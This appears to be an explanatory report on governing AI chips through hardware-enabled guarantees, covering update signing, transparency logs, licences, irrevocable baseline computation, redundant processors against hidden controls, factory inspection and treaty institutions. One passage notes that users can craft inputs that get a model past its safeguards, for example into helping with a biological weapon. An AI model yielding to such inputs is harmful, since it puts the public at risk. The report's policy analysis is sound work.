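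The first version would prevent double signing, while the second would only expose it, possibly months later. Refusal would also cause trouble if release 8 turned out to be faulty and everyone wanted to return temporarily to release 7. Backups are a problem in both versions. If A has a second device with the same key and its own counter, each device can issue a different number 42. Either the devices would have to share one counter, or the backup would have to stay locked until observers confirmed that the original no longer worked. Aarne and Petrie leave the details for further research.

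**Attestation** checks the chips instead of the signing device. Each chip would sign a statement of which firmware it was running, and the other blocs would look for chips that had not installed release 8. With rollback protection, one successful check per chip would be enough for that release.

However, A decides which chips to present. If A owns 100,000 registered chips and 98,000 report release 8, the other 2,000 could have broken down or could be running release 7 in a hidden building. Attestation therefore needs a reliable register of chips and some way to investigate any that do not report.

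### Public logs that chips check

Web browsers already use a defence against a similar kind of secret signing. Many organisations can issue the certificates used to verify a website's identity, and a dishonest or hacked one can issue a false certificate without the site's owner finding out. Certificate Transparency counters this with public, append-only logs, which anyone can add entries to but nobody should be able to remove them from. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a specification as RFC 6962 in 2013 and a revised version as RFC 9162 in 2021. Major browsers reject public certificates that lack evidence of logging, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request. Software projects use similar logs for releases.

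The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash covers the whole log. Changing any entry would change the root hash. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry takes 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version.

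A guarantee processor could refuse any update or extension that arrived without such a proof. A could still sign an extension of release 7, but its chips would not accept it until A had published it where B and C could see it. The proof could travel with the firmware file, so isolated data centres would not need an internet connection. No flexHEG exists that could run this check, but Certificate Transparency shows that the log can work on a large scale.

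A dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people. If A ran the log, it could give its chips a version containing the extension and give B and C a version without it. To prevent this, chips could require at least two blocs to countersign the log's root hash. A would then need B or C to countersign the version containing the extension, and whichever bloc did so could see the extension.

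But this remedy brings back the problem of shutdowns. If B and C both refused to countersign, A could not extend the current firmware even openly, so an extension would in practice need two signatures, though the rules require only one. The countersigning could be automatic, with a machine in each bloc approving any version that preserved the earlier entries, whatever the new ones contained. B and C could still unplug their machines, but they would find it harder to pass that off as a disagreement over the rules.

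Publication also doesn't stop A from using an extension that the rules allow. A stricter chip could refuse to extend a release once the log contained its fully signed successor. The chip would need a recent copy of the root hash, since an old copy might predate the successor.

### Proving that nobody issued a licence

Operating licences raise the same questions as updates, but far more licences are issued. If a state claims to have lost 5,000 chips, its rivals will want to know that it has not secretly licensed them.

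Anyone who has a licence can easily prove that a state issued it by showing it and checking the signature, but it is much harder to prove that a state issued none. A signature is a small file that can be kept in a hidden data centre, and making it leaves no trace outside the device that signed it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that proving a stakeholder did not sign an update would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device containing its private key. The same reasoning applies to licences.

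Suppose a state's key exists in three sealed HSMs with counters that nobody can reset, and the counters show 812, 640 and 0 signatures, or 1,452 in total. If the state can produce all 1,452 signed files and none covers the missing chips, it has good evidence that it has not licensed them. If it can produce only 1,451, the remaining file could be a licence for those chips. The evidence has to account for every copy of the key throughout its life, so the total proves nothing if one HSM has been destroyed without a final reading or someone copied the key before the observers arrived.

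A public log makes the task easier if chips reject unlogged licences. A secret licence would then not work, so the state would only need to show that the log contained no licence for the missing chips. The proof can be short if the log is sorted by chip number. For example, the log operator can show that chip 4,417 has no licence by proving that the entries for chips 4,416 and 4,420 are next to each other. The log does not help with chips that somebody has physically altered to skip the check.

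Licences would have to be recorded differently from firmware, because a public list of licensed chips could reveal who owns how much computing power. The log could instead contain hashes of licences, combined with random numbers to prevent guessing, but outsiders would then need the owner's help to interpret the entries. The amount of data is another problem. In Petrie's example of two billion licences a day, a separate proof for each licence would need 31 hashes, or about one kilobyte, for a total of roughly two terabytes a day. Logging one licence per batch of chips would reduce the amount of data but make the log less useful for tracking individual chips.

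An owner whose licence request goes unanswered also needs to prove that something did not happen, in this case that the authority issued no licence. An authority can refuse a request by not answering it, then claim that the request never arrived. If owners could record their requests in the log, a request dated 1 March with no licence by 30 March would be evidence of the delay. The authority might try to keep the request out of its own log, so owners would also need access to a log run by another state.

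## Computation that no authority can forbid

Public logs can expose a secret signature, and a rival can veto an unfair rule, but neither safeguard protects a chip owner from a restriction that every approver openly supports. The owner is protected only if some computation needs no current permission. The baseline ruleset is meant to guarantee this by setting the minimum that a chip still permits when its licence or ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because no authority could revoke it. Aarne and Petrie add that governments could not then censor small AI models everywhere, since owners could always run them. The baseline, like the rest of the flexHEG design, has not been built.

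### Small clusters and approved workloads

A baseline could exempt small clusters of chips, permanently approve specific workloads, or do both.

Under the small-cluster exemption, a chip could run any program as long as its cluster was small and had little bandwidth to the outside. Without the bandwidth limit, an owner could divide 16,000 chips into 1,000 small clusters and link them into one large machine. Aarne and Petrie suggest matching the permitted size to the computing power that malicious actors could obtain anyway, for example from consumer chips. Forbidding clusters of that size would burden lawful users and do little to stop malicious actors.

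A low bandwidth limit hampers training far more than it hampers the use of a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a switch that physically limits a group's outside connection to either 1 megabit or the usual 400 gigabits per second. Suppose several clusters are training a model with ten billion parameters together and must exchange two bytes per parameter after each step. Each exchange takes 0.4 seconds over the fast connection and about 44 hours over the slow one. Either connection can send a page of text from a finished model in a fraction of a second.

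A chip might be able to check the size of its own cluster by using a protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose for encrypting traffic between chips. The owner declares which devices will communicate, and each guarantee processor encrypts its data so that only those devices can read it. To apply a baseline, the processor could reject any list of more than, say, 16 devices and cap all other traffic. In one version of the protocol, the processors send the list to an outside authority for approval, so the authority could stop the cluster by not responding. A baseline would need the other version, in which each processor looks up its neighbours' public keys in a table it already stores.

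Ansari rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative. Limits imposed by outside equipment, such as the switch, are a near-term option, but cameras or inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had bypassed the equipment.

Authorities would permanently approve a workload by signing it once as safe. The workload might be a particular medical model with specific safeguards, or a commonly used scientific simulation. Chips could then run it without a licence, even in clusters too large for the other exemption. The guarantee processor could recognise the workload by comparing its hash with the signed one.

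If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips used for inference (running finished models) could run without a licence, and mainly developers would have to apply for one. But a state that could sign workloads on its own could exempt its own forbidden projects. Requiring signatures from several states would prevent that, but it would also let a few of them withhold approval from a workload they disliked.

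### A hospital after its licence expires

Suppose a hospital runs its stroke-detection system on eight chips it owns, under a 90-day licence that expires on 30 June. The approvers are arguing about training runs and issue no renewals. Without a baseline of computation that no authority can forbid, the chips stop that night and doctors have to read every scan unaided.

With a small-cluster baseline, each guarantee processor confirms that it shares data with only seven other chips and lets the work continue. The system may be slower, because the minimal version that Petrie and Aarne describe would partly throttle the chips. If they ran at a quarter of their normal speed, a 30-second scan would take two minutes, which might be tolerable for one patient but not when others are waiting.

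The bandwidth limit could cause a longer delay. A 100-megabyte scan would take over 13 minutes to arrive at 1 megabit per second, which is a long time for a stroke patient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. The hospital could then have a fast incoming connection and a slow outgoing one, since it sends out only a short report. It would still be hard to train a model across several clusters, because data sent between them would have to pass through a slow outgoing connection.

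If the baseline covers only approved workloads, the hospital can keep running the signed version of its model. But if the developer releases a version in August that misses fewer strokes, the hospital cannot install it until the authorities sign it too. Under the small-cluster exemption, the hospital could both keep its current system running and improve it.

This design makes broken chips harder to replace. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses a similar one, called a "fixed set", in which chips are authorised in advance to connect only with one another. It warns that such a design would have to allow for replacements, because chips in large clusters fail often. Suppose one of the hospital's chips fails in September and the only spare dates from July. The other seven will not have the spare's public key in their tables. If the approvers control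 updates to those tables, they cannot switch the cluster off, but they can let it shrink by not approving replacements for chips that fail. The chips could instead accept any device the manufacturer has certified, though the hospital would then depend on the manufacturer.

A hospital that rented eight chips in a data center of 20,000 would benefit from the small-cluster exemption only if the cloud company could isolate those eight from the rest. Permanent approval of the hospital's workload would be more useful, because the chips could stay connected.

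### Guarantees that nobody can repair

The main weakness of an irrevocable baseline is that nobody can force an owner to repair a flaw in it. Suppose researchers discover in 2031 that the cluster check overlooks data passing through a maintenance port. The hospital would probably install the repair. A company with 16,000 chips that wanted to evade a cap on training runs could decline it and let its licences lapse. Expiry is supposed to stop violators, but it would free this company from the current rules, and the company could then use the port to run 1,000 exempt clusters as one machine.

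The approvers could reserve the power to patch the baseline by unanimous vote, but then it would not bind them when they all agreed. Keeping the permanent code short and testing it heavily before manufacture would reduce the risk but not remove it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that designers might add a baseline in later versions of flexHEG, when the technology is more mature. That would be sensible for new chips, but if older chips received the baseline through an ordinary update, another update could remove it.

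The decision to approve a workload may be wrong even if the code works perfectly. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's full potential for misuse may become clear only long after its release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, notes that users can fairly easily craft inputs that get past current models' safeguards. If someone found a prompt that made an approved model help with a biological weapon, chips would keep running the model because its hash would not have changed.

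The danger is much greater for a general-purpose chatbot than for a system that can only look for strokes in brain scans, so permanent approval makes most sense for narrow systems. However, approving general-purpose models is what would free most inference chips from licensing.

### How much computation to guarantee

Petrie and Aarne point out that a baseline set too high would limit what the approvers could govern, and one set too low would be almost the same as having no baseline. The hospital's model needs eight chips, so an exemption for single chips would not help it. But 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. If the exemption covered that many chips, a developer could exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in a little over three years without a licence.

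The draft treaty contains a possible figure in between, though that figure is meant for deciding which chips need monitoring. The treaty would prohibit clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half speed they could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year and would need about 200 years to reach 10^26. However, the treaty would also require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations, which 16 chips could reach in about a week. Even a modest baseline would therefore permit some training that cautious states would want to check.

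Any fixed figure will also go out of date. The draft treaty cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same limit on ability, a 16-chip exemption would have to shrink to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, but an irrevocable exemption cannot be reduced. If the limit is set in operations per second instead of chips, better hardware will reach it with fewer chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that a fixed limit on computation would come to cover ever smaller clusters, and perhaps even individual GPUs, so an exemption that once protected a hospital's whole cluster might eventually not cover one new chip.

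Aarne and Petrie are less worried about better algorithms, because the same advances usually make the largest models more capable too. Those with the most computing power would stay ahead and could use their models to defend against smaller ones, so it may be enough to govern the most capable models at any given time. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a stronger model could find and repair weaknesses first, but less convincing for a biological weapon, which might cause great harm before a better model could help anyone respond.

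An owner might also find ways to combine exempt clusters despite the bandwidth limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research by Douillard and colleagues in which distributed training produced models of comparable quality with less bandwidth than before, and warns that this could quickly make bandwidth limits less effective. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, but they are uncertain about training across several data centres. A thousand 16-chip clusters under one owner would be much easier to coordinate than home computers.

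The owner could also train the parts of a larger system separately. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to one or more of several specialised networks, which exchange little data with each other. A guarantee processor could not easily detect that one of these networks belonged to a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller networks to perform worse, which would limit the benefit. They suggest that regulators could look for this practice by requiring developers to report their training runs. But compulsory reports are hard to combine with an exemption for "any computation", unless a law, rather than the chip, requires them.

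### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet would allow new rules only if they are more permissive than the old ones. It would therefore protect whatever freedom owners have at any given time, whereas a baseline protects a fixed minimum.

A chip could easily apply a ratchet to a single number, such as a cap on the size of training runs. It would accept an update that raised the cap from 10^26 to 10^27 operations and reject one that lowered it. Comparing two versions of a program is much harder. A new version might raise the cap but also slow some kinds of calculation, and no general method can determine from the code of any two programs whether one permits everything the other does.

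Optional updates avoid this problem, because the owner decides whether a release is an improvement. The hospital could decline an update that required its chips to report to an outside server. Aarne and Petrie note that the approvers could not later add new mechanisms, such as operating licences, to the chips of owners who refused them. This would prevent a common form of abuse, in which an authority gains a limited power and then expands it.

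Owners may have less choice in practice. Nvidia's tracking software was optional until the company made it a condition of partnership for some foreign cloud firms, and a manufacturer could refuse support to owners who declined an update. A government could order companies on its territory to install an update. Only the chip's owner would have this choice, so a newspaper renting computing power would get whatever rules its cloud company had accepted.

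A ratchet rules out tightening the rules later, so it suits strict first rules better than permissive ones. Aarne and Petrie think governments might be justified in starting with strict rules and adding exceptions later if a major accident convinced them that advanced AI was dangerous but left them very unsure how dangerous.

Blocking all large workloads on the new chips would be less drastic at first than it sounds, because almost all existing chips would lack the restrictions. The new chips might first go to data centres that ran only approved models. Research would move to them gradually, after a pause prompted by the accident, and later updates would allow more uses, including important work unrelated to AI.

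Owners could have a good reason to install those updates. For example, chips used for research could block the transfer of an advanced model to any chip whose firmware couldn't enforce the model's safeguards. A data centre owner who wanted the model would have to update, but nobody could shut the data centre down if the owner refused.

Even so, starting with a strict limit gives the approvers a great deal of power. If each exception needs every state's signature, one state could demand a concession before allowing the types of model that its rival develops. A mistaken exception would be permanent for owners who declined to give it up. Better algorithms could also make workloads below the original limit dangerous, though Aarne and Petrie point out that older, uncontrolled chips would create this problem anyway. The case for a strict start is strongest if the approvers agree in advance what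 evidence would justify an exception, though the chips could not enforce that agreement.

### Rules about future rules

A ratchet is one example of a rule that restricts future rules. If chips could reliably block unfair rulesets, states might be more willing to accept being outvoted. The obvious rule would be that no ruleset may disadvantage a particular state, but nobody has shown how to write that rule in code.

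A cap on traffic between chips, for example, might slow one state's data centres by 5% and another's by a third. To detect the difference, a guarantee processor would need data on which chips each state owned and what it ran on them. States would consider much of this data secret. The difference could also change within a year if the second state bought newer chips.

A rule requiring equal effects would block almost every restriction. For example, a cap on very large training runs restricts only the states capable of them, but an agreement might need such a cap. To allow this cap and reject an unfair one, the chip would have to determine whether a real danger justified the unequal effects.

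Banning any rule that names a country or a list of chips would be easier, but it would still allow the cap on traffic, which names neither. It would also allow a rule that applied only to chips with less than a certain amount of memory, even if one state owned nearly all of those chips. A chip can check what a rule mentions but not how the rule would affect a state, because that depends on facts outside the chip.

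States could more realistically agree on a numerical floor, for example that no future cap on training runs may fall below 10^25 operations. But an update could leave the cap at 10^25 and add a delay before every operation, so that no run of that size would ever finish. The permanent part of the chip would therefore have to guarantee a minimum speed as well as check the cap. Each addition strengthens the protection but also adds code that nobody can repair.

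### Which chips the rules cover

Another way to limit an authority is to keep most devices outside its control. Aarne and Petrie say that only specialised AI chips, not personal communication devices, should have enforcement functions. A government that abused its control over AI data centres would then gain no new way to disable its citizens' phones.

Gaming GPUs are a harder case, because the best are not much less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie still think governments could probably exempt them. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would likely notice a large company or state using them in bulk, and there may be too few for anyone to build a stockpile that rivals the largest data centres. Recalling the ones already sold would be impractical, so restrictions on new ones would do little to stop a malicious user. If small quantities proved dangerous, governments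 could encourage manufacturers to sell most consumer chips in a more limited form, like games consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software.

Better algorithms would also make this exemption harder to maintain. The paper proposing the draft treaty warns that if the historical trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It describes monitoring them as probably infeasible and morally undesirable. Instead, it proposes restricting research into more efficient algorithms and verifying this partly through intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Personal computers would stay free of controls, but scientists would lose some freedom to do and publish research, so limiting which hardware is covered does not guarantee that the agreement as a whole will be narrow.

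The approvers could still favour some owners of controlled chips unless the same permission worked on every chip. *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes such a permission. Industrial AI chips would need three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so those that worked on one chip would work on all of them. The bodies therefore could not stop one newspaper's chips while leaving its competitors' running.

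Buterin would favour such a scheme only if he became convinced that liability rules were not enough. It would be meant to allow a cut of 90–99% in the world's available computing power for one or two years during a crisis. He would exempt consumer hardware, partly to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. The design prevents favouritism in shutting down chips, but it makes every shutdown very large. A hospital's industrial chips would stop along with those in AI laboratories unless the hospital's chips also had a baseline. The bodies also could not refuse permission only to smuggled chips, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons governments want licences.

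### What a chip could enforce by itself

The rule that permissions must work on every device is the easiest of these protections to build. The chip only has to check a signature that contains no device number, and it needs no information about its owner. A ratchet on one number is also simple to build.

A small-cluster baseline is possible in principle but requires much more. Its code would have to be stored in memory that no update can change, and the circuits it needs to let data through would have to be protected from updates too. Otherwise a valid update could delete the baseline or block the traffic it permits. The owner would also need to be able to switch to the baseline at any time. If it took effect only when the current ruleset expired, the approvers could sign a ruleset harsher than the baseline and renew it indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie envisage states reverting to the baseline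 when they dislike a new ruleset, so rollback protection would have to make an exception for it.

A chip could accept a signature it had already received for an approved workload, but it could not make the authorities sign another. Limits on which devices the rules cover depend even more on promises. A laptop without a guarantee processor cannot enforce a flexHEG ruleset, but governments could require that processor in next year's model, and manufacturers can already change the behaviour of many devices by signing new firmware. People would have to judge whether a rule treats states fairly, and they would need an institution in which to argue about it.

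Even a perfect baseline would last only as long as the chip. If frontier developers replace their hardware every three or four years, the approvers could leave existing guarantees intact but order manufacturers to give the next generation a lower baseline or none. The hospital could keep its old chips, but not forever. Its own government could also seize the chips or cut off their electricity at any time, because the baseline prevents only a shutdown through the chip itself.

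## Making sure the hardware has no hidden controls

Voting rules, expiry dates and baseline rulesets all depend on a chip doing only what its published design says. Suppose an update needs signatures from four of five states, but the guarantee processor also responds to a secret command known to one of them. That state could spy on the chips or stop them without any signatures, however well the others guarded their keys. China raised a similar worry about Nvidia's chips in 2025. Watching a chip work normally does not rule out a hidden function, because the function may do nothing until someone uses it.

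A state would need evidence that the design contains no hidden function and that the chips it receives match the design. It would need both because the designers could plant a hidden function in the design, or the factory could add one during manufacturing. FlexHEG's proponents have suggested ways to check both, but these remain proposals.

### Reviewing an existing design or starting again

Aarne and Petrie compare three approaches: reviewing an existing design, designing a new one jointly, and having rival blocs supply parts that check each other. They expect an international body to begin with existing technology, because it will need a standard quickly.

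Commercial security features make a poor permanent standard. They are often so tightly integrated with the rest of a manufacturer's proprietary chip that other firms could not copy them separately. Their designers mostly planned for commercial threats rather than foreign intelligence agencies. Chip firms also hurry products to market, and few buyers can judge how secure a chip is.

Open-source designs avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan is a published design for a "root of trust", a small security processor that checks a device's firmware before it runs. Caliptra is a similar design meant to be built into larger data-centre chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of them into a guarantee processor. That would take a lot of work, since neither was made to monitor an AI chip's traffic. Ideally, Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to recheck the work of one of the 192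 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would require far more computing power than a small security processor has. They estimate that designing a suitable open-source block would take 10 to 40 person-years. A more powerful processor would also give reviewers more circuitry to check.

Publishing a design is not enough to rule out hidden controls, as the case of Dual_EC_DRBG shows. In 2006 NIST published this method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. The standard contained two constants but did not explain how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept a related secret number that made the output predictable. Nobody could tell from the constants whether this had happened. Many people suspect the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, of planting the weakness, though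 Aarne and Petrie describe its role as speculation. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

That standard was fully public, but its readers could not see the reasons behind it. They would have had much less to suspect if the designers had generated the constants by a published procedure that left them no choice over the values.

Unexplained choices can also make people distrust sound work. People suspected the NSA of weakening DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s, partly because the agency had influenced some of its internal tables without saying why. Around 1990, academics discovered a new code-breaking technique and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. DES's short key was a real weakness, but explaining the tables at the start might have prevented years of suspicion about them.

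In a review of an existing guarantee processor, the designers would need to justify each choice to experts from rival states. If some states remained suspicious, all of them could design a new processor together, explaining their choices as they went. A participant that wanted an unusual component would have to show why it was better than the alternatives. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a state taking part in the design could introduce a subtle flaw that the others would find very hard to rule out, perhaps one that later exempted only its own chips from the rules.

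Whether to adapt an existing design or create a new one jointly may depend on the component. Reviewers can check a processor's logic and firmware after they have been designed, sometimes by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Aarne and Petrie think existing designs for these could probably be adapted. The science of physical defences is less developed, and such defences are harder to prove correct, so the pair think the enclosure is more likely to need a new joint design.

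### Two processors that must agree

Rivals that cannot agree on a single design could each supply a guarantee processor. For example, blocs A and B could build separate processors to the same specification, with both included in every chip. Each processor would receive the same inputs and compute a result independently. A simple comparison circuit would pass on the result only if the two results matched, and otherwise lock the device.

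| Situation | A's processor | B's processor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work, no interference | Allows it | Allows it | The work runs |
| Forbidden work, no interference | Blocks it | Blocks it | The work does not run |
| A secretly tells its processor to allow forbidden work | Allows it | Blocks it | The device locks |
| A secretly tells its processor to alter data | Passes altered data | Passes correct data | The device locks |
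| A secretly tells its processor to block permitted work | Blocks it | Allows it | The device locks |

A's backdoor cannot make the chip break the rules or pass on corrupted data, because B's processor would give a different result and the chip would stop. But A can still use the backdoor to stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk that a compromised one sabotages the chip. A licence that needs every state's signature has the same weakness, because any one state can stop the chip by refusing to sign.

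With three processors, the device could follow any two that agreed, so one compromised processor could neither control the chip nor halt it. Engineers already use this arrangement in safety-critical systems to tolerate faults. But if two rival blocs, A and B, each supply one processor, someone else has to supply the third. If that supplier were A's ally, A and its ally could outvote B on every chip.

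Investigators could also discourage sabotage by rerunning the recorded inputs on a trusted copy of the published code to see which processor had gone wrong. That might expose A, but only after the data centre had stopped. A might not care about being exposed during a war, and in peacetime it could blame a manufacturing fault.

Two chips with separate clocks, random-number generators and signing keys will also produce different outputs even if neither is compromised. To keep these differences from registering as disagreements, designers must give the chips shared inputs or compare only their decisions. Aarne and Petrie don't discuss these details.

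As an illustration, they suppose that security overhead rises from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which they do not think would make the proposal unworkable. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the extra five percentage points would come to $150 million. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the tolerable increase in cost is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. By that estimate, redundant processors would need more support than an ordinary regulatory mandate.

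Countries outside both blocs could trust the paired processors as long as they did not expect A and B to collude.

### Who should build the enclosure

Someone who could reach the comparison circuit could defeat both processors, so both blocs have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. An intruder who knew a secret weakness in one enclosure would still have to get through the other.

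A cheaper option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips. Bloc A would want the enclosures it built for bloc B's chips to be strong, because they would stop B from evading the rules. If A planted a weakness that could be exploited only with physical access, the weakness would be of little use to A as long as B kept A's agents away from the chips.

Aarne and Petrie argue that neither bloc should build the other's guarantee processor. If bloc A built bloc B's, for example, a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let A restrict B's chips in unexpected ways. The processor normally handles data and instructions from outside, so keeping A's agents out of the building would not prevent this.

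### A tamper response with no remote trigger

The argument for letting a rival build the enclosure fails if the enclosure can destroy the chip on command. If the guarantee processor could trigger the tamper response, then a hidden command or even a properly signed update could burn out the chips in a whole data centre. That damage would be permanent, whereas chips disabled by a lapsed licence work again once it is renewed.

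Petrie and colleagues would make tamper detection and response self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor. The sensors would connect directly to the circuit that erases the keys or disables the chip. That circuit would accept no commands from the network or the firmware, so the approvers could not trigger it remotely, even by unanimous vote.

The enclosure can still report a break-in despite this separation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped sending it. A one-way connection could carry the signal out without letting orders in.

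The drawback is that nobody could correct the response remotely either. If the sensors mistook a cooling failure for an intrusion, no update could fix them before the next failure. An early flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists a fail-safe that would automatically destroy the chip if its protective system lost power. This would deter an owner from disconnecting the sensors, but a dead battery could also destroy the chip.

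A tamper-evident enclosure has no destructive function to misuse. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for this hardware, by analogy with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. Tamper evidence would not stop an owner from openly breaking the seals, but countries that mainly feared sabotage of their own chips would have good reason to prefer it.

### Overseeing production

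The 2024 memo left the security of the assembly chain out of its scope. Aarne and Petrie later proposed several layers of checks on it:

- **Fabrication:** Manufacturing equipment could be locked to the approved design, so that making anything else would require authorisation from an international representative. Cameras and at least one observer from each major bloc would watch the factory, and staff would undergo background checks.
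- **Testing:** Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites, so a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a friendly one.
- **Transport:** Components would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
- **Distribution:** Each customer would receive a random mix of devices.

An international body could do this work, or each major member state could send its own inspectors. A state worried about sabotage would probably want its own people there. Aarne and Petrie also propose paying outsiders to find weaknesses in the process and inviting intelligence agencies to test it, with rewards for those that succeed.

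Inspectors would then examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would test the devices' behaviour, set off the tamper response to check that it works, and take detailed images of at least some of the chips. Reviewers would also have to trace every connection leading into the tamper response to show that nothing but tampering can set it off.

If a batch contains *n* compromised devices and inspectors sample each device with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one bad device is

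1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Compromised devices | Chance of picking at least one if inspectors sample 1 in 1,000 | If they sample 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

Aarne and Petrie mistakenly describe the formula as the probability of sampling none of the bad devices, but they correctly interpret their 63% figure as the chance of catching the batch.

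However, inspectors may sample a bad device without recognising it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they might save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If only imaging could reveal a backdoor present in 1,000 devices, imaging one in ten of the sampled chips would cut the chance of finding it from 63% to about 10%.

Sampling works best against large-scale sabotage. A state that wanted to disable a rival's data centres would need hidden controls in thousands of chips, and inspectors would probably pick some of them. Random distribution helps more than sampling against a spy, who might need only one device to steal a powerful model. If ten compromised devices were scattered among a million and the target bought 50,000, it would have about a 40% chance of receiving at least one, and the spy would not know in advance whether it would.

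### Matching a chip to its design

Engineers describe a processor in code, which software turns into a physical layout of transistors and wires. Inspectors who image a finished chip see only the layout, so they have to show that it implements the code and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists this comparison among the open research problems for verification that relies on a chip's built-in security features. Until it is solved, even detailed images will give inspectors only limited assurance that a chip has no hidden controls.

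Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspection might be easier with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic is set after manufacture by a configuration file. Outsiders can audit the file, and the chip's regular structure may make unexpected circuitry easier to spot. Owners could also use different configurations that do the same job, making it harder for someone tampering with the chip at the factory to predict what each part would do.

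A state can inspect its own chips without a rival's permission, and could dismantle as many as it was willing to lose. But an enclosure built to keep intruders out also obstructs inspectors, so it would make sense to sample chips both before and after sealing.

Checks would have to continue after the chips were installed, in case someone altered them later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors choose chips at random by identification number and that the data-centre operator give them access. Video cameras could watch the chips between visits, though Aarne and Petrie say the cameras must not reveal what the chips are computing. They would also have devices log when they were switched off, so that owners had to explain the gaps.

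### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Petrie and Aarne argue that open hardware would not have to expose chip companies' trade secrets, because only the guarantee processor has to be open, and it does not need the techniques that make the AI chip fast. If manufacturers built the processor into the AI chip, they could keep it in a separate block and publish only that block.

This protects the companies, but the AI chip stays closed and could still contain a hidden function. In the interlock design, the guarantee processor could block an unauthorised message to the AI chip if it recognised one, but it could not stop a hidden function that needed no outside command. Opening the whole AI chip would give better assurance but harm its maker far more. Starting from an open design would mean giving up performance, because existing open-source processors are much slower than the best AI hardware,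 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The paper also notes that gaining mutual trust in a complete data centre might take years of collaboration.

The other objection is that publishing the design helps attackers. Makers of physical security devices often keep their defences secret, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. But they answer that the most important potential attackers are the participating states, which would presumably know how the oversight system worked anyway. Secrecy would therefore mainly stop independent researchers from looking for flaws.

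That answer works well for the states in the agreement, but less well for criminals and outside states, who might learn something useful from a published enclosure design. The participants could limit the most sensitive details to their own experts and vetted researchers. But outside states and ordinary chip owners would then have to take the participants' word that the enclosure contained no hidden controls.

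## Institutions, votes and legal remedies

Even a chip that inspectors have shown to be free of hidden controls will carry out an unfair order if enough approvers have signed it. Treaties, statutes and courts would have to settle who may propose a rule, what counts as a threat to security, who hears an owner's complaint, and what officials may do in an emergency, because code cannot. The proposals for governing AI chips cover these questions in much less detail than they cover the technology.

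### Who would decide

Most plans for international control of AI name a governing body but leave open how it would vote and who could challenge it. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, the campaign group PauseAI proposes an international AI safety agency, Tolga Bilge proposes a safety and cooperation commission, and Miotti and Wasil propose a UN treaty to create an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Ansari summarises two more plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would combine an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on computation caps, offline licences and chip registries. Ansari considers the international proposals conceptual or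 at an early stage of negotiation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves the method of issuing licences mainly to policymakers.

The most detailed proposal for institutions is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General to lead a technical body for four years. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General would propose changes to definitions and safeguards. Other states could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The Council's own amendments would take effect as soon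 as its members agreed. All parties could attend a review conference every three years.

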